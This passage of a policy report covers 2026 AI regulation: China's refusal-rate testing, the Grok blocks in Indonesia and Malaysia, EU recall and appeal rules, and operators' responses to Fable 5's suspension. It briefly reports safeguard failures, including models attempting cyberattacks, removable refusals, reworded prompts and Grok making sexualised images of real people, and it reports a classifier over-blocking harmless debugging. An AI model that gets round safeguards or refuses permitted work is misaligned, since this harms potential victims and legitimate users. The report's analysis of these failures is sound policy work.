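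The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and followed a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. Assessors work from banks of questions on 31 listed risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights.

| Check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
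| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The test questions include Chinese culture, history and politics, and subjects such as health and gender, so that a service can't avoid whole topics that might cause trouble. Few Western regulators require anything similar.

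With 300 questions, the required refusal rate allows 15 failures. If the service's true failure rate is $q$ and the questions are a random sample, the chance that it passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{300}{k}q^k(1-q)^{300-k}$$

A service that really refuses 97% of such questions would pass about 98% of the time, and one that refuses 93% would pass about 10% of the time. The sample is large enough to catch a clearly bad service, but a service near the passing threshold could fail one month and pass the next without changing anything.

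Even a service that passes may answer one forbidden question in 20. That may be tolerable to a censor who wants most people to see acceptable answers most of the time. The same standard would be far too weak for a model that can help make a biological weapon, since a persistent attacker needs only one useful answer. The test also measures refusals on a fixed set of questions, which attackers can reword.

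None of the 31 risks in China's assessment concerns how skilled a model is, for example at breaking into a company's network. A service could therefore do well on the assessment and still help with cyberattacks. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks they set. That result doesn't contradict a pass in China, because the two tests measure different things.

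### Blocking Grok on the strength of its output

Indonesia and Malaysia had much simpler evidence to judge in January 2026. People had been using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures and post them. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.

The pictures were public and showed that Grok could make them and that its safeguards had not prevented this, so neither government had to measure what the underlying model could do. Other software could already make such pictures, but to victims this did not excuse Grok, which made them quickly and within a network where they could spread. Nobody therefore had to estimate how much Grok added to existing tools.

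Malaysia's regulator had written to X and to Grok's developer, xAI, before it blocked Grok. It complained that the companies, in their replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse, while it wanted safeguards that prevented the pictures. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added restrictions. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

Judging a model by its output works when the harm is visible and each case does limited damage. Officials can see what is wrong with a picture and check later whether the product still makes such pictures. This method would be reckless for biological weapons, where the first clear sign of harm might be an outbreak. It would also miss most cyberattacks, because victims rarely know which model, if any, wrote the attacker's code. For these risks, governments need to test capability before any harm occurs.

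### Speed and evidence

The fastest decisions were based on the least testing that outsiders could check. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning, and Indonesia blocked Grok about two weeks after the pictures began to spread. The Commission has formal powers to demand documents and test models, but it will have taken at least four months from the first disclosures just to open an investigation.

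Part of that delay is due to its powers starting in August. Part is due to the fact that it takes longer to determine how companies contain their tests than whether a picture is abusive. The break-ins were also over, so a slow procedure did less harm than it would have done with Fable 5 and Grok, which were still on sale.

Delays would do serious harm if officials had good evidence that attackers were using a new jailbreak against hospitals. The European Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests a model's withdrawal, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't require one. The Commission could therefore in principle act faster than it has so far, though it has not yet shown how fast.

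The evidence available to outsiders also varies. Anyone could look at Grok's pictures. China's standard is public, so companies know which rates they have to reach, but outsiders usually don't see the results. The American order keeps the test secret. In Europe, developers that follow the Code document their reasoning for the AI Office, and the Commission has to state the purpose of each request, but the public sees little of either. A company's rivals may have good reason to welcome that secrecy, because a full account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But the secrecy also means the public has to trust a decision without knowing whether officials based it on the model's abilities or on the failure of a safeguard.

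### Appeal

European law gives developers the clearest way to challenge a decision. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which reproduces the relevant part of the AI Act's preamble, they have the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety. Under that article, authorities must give the exact grounds for a decision and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they decide, unless the matter is too urgent. The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

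These rights matter a great deal when a decision mixes findings about capability and safeguards. If officials order a recall because of a jailbreak, the developer can ask whether they compared the jailbroken model's answers with those of other models. If officials base the recall on the model's abilities, the developer can ask whether they tested the product that customers use. The developer needs to know the grounds for the recall to make either argument well.

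The American order offers nothing similar, because formally there is no decision for a company to appeal. A developer that agrees to delay a model, as the government asked OpenAI to do, also has little to challenge in court. When the government acts under export control law instead, most of the usual rules for court review of agency decisions don't apply. The leaked bill would have given developers by far the strongest protection, because it would have involved a judge before any block took effect.

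China's Interim Measures provide no special appeal process for a company whose filing fails, so it would have to rely on general administrative law. In Indonesia and Malaysia, X and xAI regained access by changing the product and negotiating. This approach is quick, but it works best for a company willing to accept the government's account of what went wrong.

### Open-weight models

All these arrangements work much better on a service than on downloadable weights. Malaysia could block Grok's website, but not copies of a model running on people's own computers.

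The EU's rules formally apply to open-weight models. According to the European Commission, a developer counts as a provider if it places a model on the European market, whether or not it charges for it and wherever the company is based. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some transparency duties, but the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made clear that the exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes a sufficiently large model for European users therefore has the same duty as Anthropic to assess the model's risks.

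If the Commission decided after release that Kimi K3.1 Pro was too dangerous, it could ask Moonshot to withdraw the model and fine the company for refusing, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep working. The power to recall, the strongest in the Act, would therefore have almost no effect here unless the Commission used it within hours of publication.

The American arrangements depend on developers agreeing to take part. Chinese laboratories have little reason to show their models to the NSA before publishing them, and none has signed the accord. CAISI can usefully test a published model and warn defenders about it, but by then a developer in another country has already decided to release it.

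China could stop its own companies from publishing weights, and it already has an assessment procedure that runs before launch. But the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public inside China, and they exempt development that isn't offered to that public. Publishing weights for the world to download is not necessarily such a service. Even if Beijing extended the assessment to those releases, officials would not learn from the current questions how well a model can hack once someone has removed its refusals.

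For an open-weight model, a government would have to judge the model's capability before publication, assume that someone will soon remove its refusals, and be able to block its release. Amodei's proposal comes closest to this, because its tests are mandatory and the government could block a release before it happens. The leaked bill would make blocking a release much harder, because officials would have to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent while the weights were still on the developer's servers and had not yet harmed anyone.

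## What operators do when safeguards or access change

An operator is an organisation that builds on or uses a model made by someone else. The company that sells the dental booking system would be one if it used Fable 5 to debug its code. Approval for release means that the company can buy the model, but doesn't guarantee that the model will stay on sale, accept all of the company's harmless work or answer every request itself. Fable 5's customers had all three problems in 2026.

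### Lost access, blocked work and weaker answers

Fable 5's customers lost access within hours on 12 June, but the direct damage was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most large companies had not yet built the model into their products. Even so, Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of launch, Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. Those figures come from AI Gateway, the cloud company's service for passing customers' requests on to many different models. Losing a model that a company had relied on for a year would be much worse, and the supplier might be legally barred from giving any warning.

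A company can also depend on a model without realising it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms and code-management tools may call a model in the background, and that some switch to the newest model automatically.

When Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after.

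| Type of work | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor blames the classifier for the drop in debugging scores. That is plausible, because Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more debugging, but other changes to the product could also explain the drop. An accountant using Fable 5 might have noticed no change in July, while the dental programmer could have found it much worse for her work.

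According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, search results and material from connected programs as well as typed messages. A few lines in an old log could therefore get the programmer blocked, even if the programmer typed nothing suspicious.

Customers may also pay for one model and get another's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways in June. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the first case. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points. A customer therefore can't tell from an overall score how often the stronger model will answer questions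 in its field.

When a request falls back to Opus, customers pay Opus's rate for the answer. To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests it blocks before producing any output, including those blocked by the biology classifier.

### What each response costs

| Response | Problem it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several providers | Losing a model | Adapting and testing the work on each model |
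| Repeating tests after each safeguard change | Not noticing blocked work or weaker answers | Model fees and staff time |
| The operator's own filters and logs | Not knowing which model answered; avoidable blocks | Engineering, and storing sensitive text |
| Identity and nationality checks | Orders that cover only some users | Collecting personal data and getting legal advice |
| Applying for trusted access | Blocks on legitimate security work | Paperwork, stricter security and waiting |

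Switching models can be a one-line change on a service such as AI Gateway, but checking that the replacement works takes more work because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Forrester recommends testing fallbacks in advance, listing every workflow that depends on one named model, and asking suppliers which models their products use. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* adds that companies should choose a fallback based on the risk of the work rather than accept Anthropic's default. The dental company might let an older model draft appointment reminders but stop automatic code changes. People may have to take back work that only the strongest model could do well enough.

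A second supplier helps less if the same government can restrict both. While Fable 5 was offline in June, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Forrester suggests foreign providers as backups, but warns that replacing an American provider with a foreign one only changes which government a company depends on. Gartner advises companies to check what their contracts say about availability, since most were not written with a government suspension in mind.

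Operators should use their own work in repeated tests, because Mercor's results varied so much by task. The tests can be cheap. Within a day of Fable 5.1's release, Kryukov and Petrov (*Agents on Rails*, 2026) had tried it on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, and the model succeeded in 58 of them. Kryukov and Petrov also noted that it "does security work now".

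A test that small can easily miss a large change, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs of each version. For a fall from 65% to 55%, that is about 370 runs, or roughly $440 per version at the price of the Rails test. With 63 runs of each, the chance of detecting the fall would be only about one in five.

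Operators also can't rely on a new model name as the signal to test, because safeguards can change while the name stays the same. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August in its own apps and platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until they did, customers who bought Fable 5 from different sellers could have different requests blocked.

Logs help only if they record blocked requests and changes of model. If Fable 5's classifiers block a request and the operator has not set up a fallback, the response includes a reason for stopping but has code 200, which normally means success. Software that counts only error codes would miss the block. In Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, evaluators had to search a separate log to find out when Opus 4.8 had taken over. Greenberg Traurig also recommends recording when access to a suspended model ended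 and which model replaced it.

An operator can use its own filter to remove irrelevant files before they reach the classifier, or to send likely security work straight to Opus, the weaker model. But an overly cautious filter will also send the programmer's ordinary debugging to Opus, which the company was trying to avoid.

An operator could not have kept its access to Fable 5 in June by checking nationality on its own. Suppose the dental company employs a Canadian programmer in Ohio. The order would have barred her from the model even if she used it only through an internal company tool. The company could have blocked her and kept perfect records, but Anthropic would still have switched the model off for everyone. Forrester argues that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it and its customers had been able to prove that foreign nationals had no access. Proving this would be hard,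 especially when other companies resell the model.

Such checks are therefore useful mainly if the developer and the government agree in advance to accept them. They also require a company's legal, privacy and personnel staff to decide what citizenship data to collect and who may see it. An easier first step is to list which offices and staff use each model, directly or through other software, and to collect citizenship data only if a new order requires it.

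### What security teams lost and what they can get now

Security teams often want a model for the very requests that its safeguards block. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) quotes the June open letter, whose signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The complaint applied more to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, whose classifiers already blocked much security work. But Fable 5 could still repair faulty code, and teams lost that too.

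Project Glasswing's members also lost access to Mythos 5, and at first the government allowed only American organisations to regain it. On 1 July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it was still unclear whether the EU would get access.

Some security teams had access to OpenAI's cyber programmes as well as Anthropic's, which left them much better placed in June than teams that relied on Anthropic alone. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI was opening its own cyber tools to more users who verified their identity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of a newer model for defenders, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

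Anthropic has since expanded its own verification programme. Since October, it has offered these tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building attacks | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
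| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In June, Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* called Anthropic's definition of a defender too narrow because it left out groups such as companies' own security teams and open-source maintainers. Both groups can now apply for Defense Access, which answers much of that complaint. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

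The higher tiers still favour established organisations. A freelance penetration tester, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems, can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover that work. A small testing firm without recognised credentials, such as an industry accreditation, must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. Firms also need background checks, controlled devices and login methods that resist phishing. An organisation can have at most 75 people with Red Team Access, and its administrators count towards that limit if it uses Anthropic's developer console. If it exceeds the limit there, all its user groups in the programme lose access until it is back under the limit.

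Approval for internal work doesn't cover work for clients. A security firm needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain data, which can be a serious obstacle for organisations with confidential material. In June, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

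A team with trusted access can still lose it suddenly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the June order applied to everyone, including the most trusted customers.

### Whether restrictions pushed users to Chinese models

Four days after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which costs much less than Fable 5. Fortune (2026) mentioned the release and reported that some experts think American technology policies sometimes help Chinese developers.

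The best evidence that users switched because of the ban comes from *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. The analysis reports that GLM's share rose from zero to 6.7% over the same period, but its daily figures for an older GLM model imply that GLM started at about 2%.

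Anthropic's loss is too small to explain most of GLM's growth. Its weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, while GLM reached about 2.1 trillion. Even if every lost token went to GLM, that would be only 15% of GLM's traffic. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of a growing market, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens, which is still less than half of GLM's traffic. Some of those tokens may have gone elsewhere, and a cheap new model would have attracted users even without a ban.

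Chinese models were also popular well before June. American companies had sent them more than 30% of their tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, according to Quartz (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share on AI Gateway rose from under 1% to 17% in May.

Growth in the use of open-weight models did not slow after Fable 5 returned, which suggests that the ban was not the main cause. Their share of AI Gateway's tokens rose from 29% in June to 36% in July. It reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). New models such as Kimi K3 contributed to that growth.

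Anthropic kept its paying customers overall. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of spending on AI Gateway at 65.1% in July, up from 61% in June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from the spending-management company Ramp, reports that 43.8% of the American businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic in August, slightly more than in July.

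Vercel found that Fable 5's daily traffic returned to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. We can't tell from that share how many of the June teams had left. If 100 teams used Fable 5 in June and 1,000 used it in July, all 100 could have come back and 90% of the July teams would still be new. To show lasting damage, Vercel would have to report how many of the June teams returned.

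Companies that explained their choice mostly cited cost or better results on specialised work. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and GLM (Fortune, 2026). Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). The company's technology chief argued that specialising an open model could produce good results at lower cost.

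The ban may have sent some users to GLM-5.2, but price and new releases explain the broader shift better. Security teams could be an exception, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would build attacks when the request wasn't openly malicious. The usage figures don't separate security work from other uses, so they can't show how many teams switched for that reason.

An operator that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids sudden withdrawals and safeguard changes, but it has to pay for the computers and provide its own filters and monitoring. It still faces political risk, as the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models in July.
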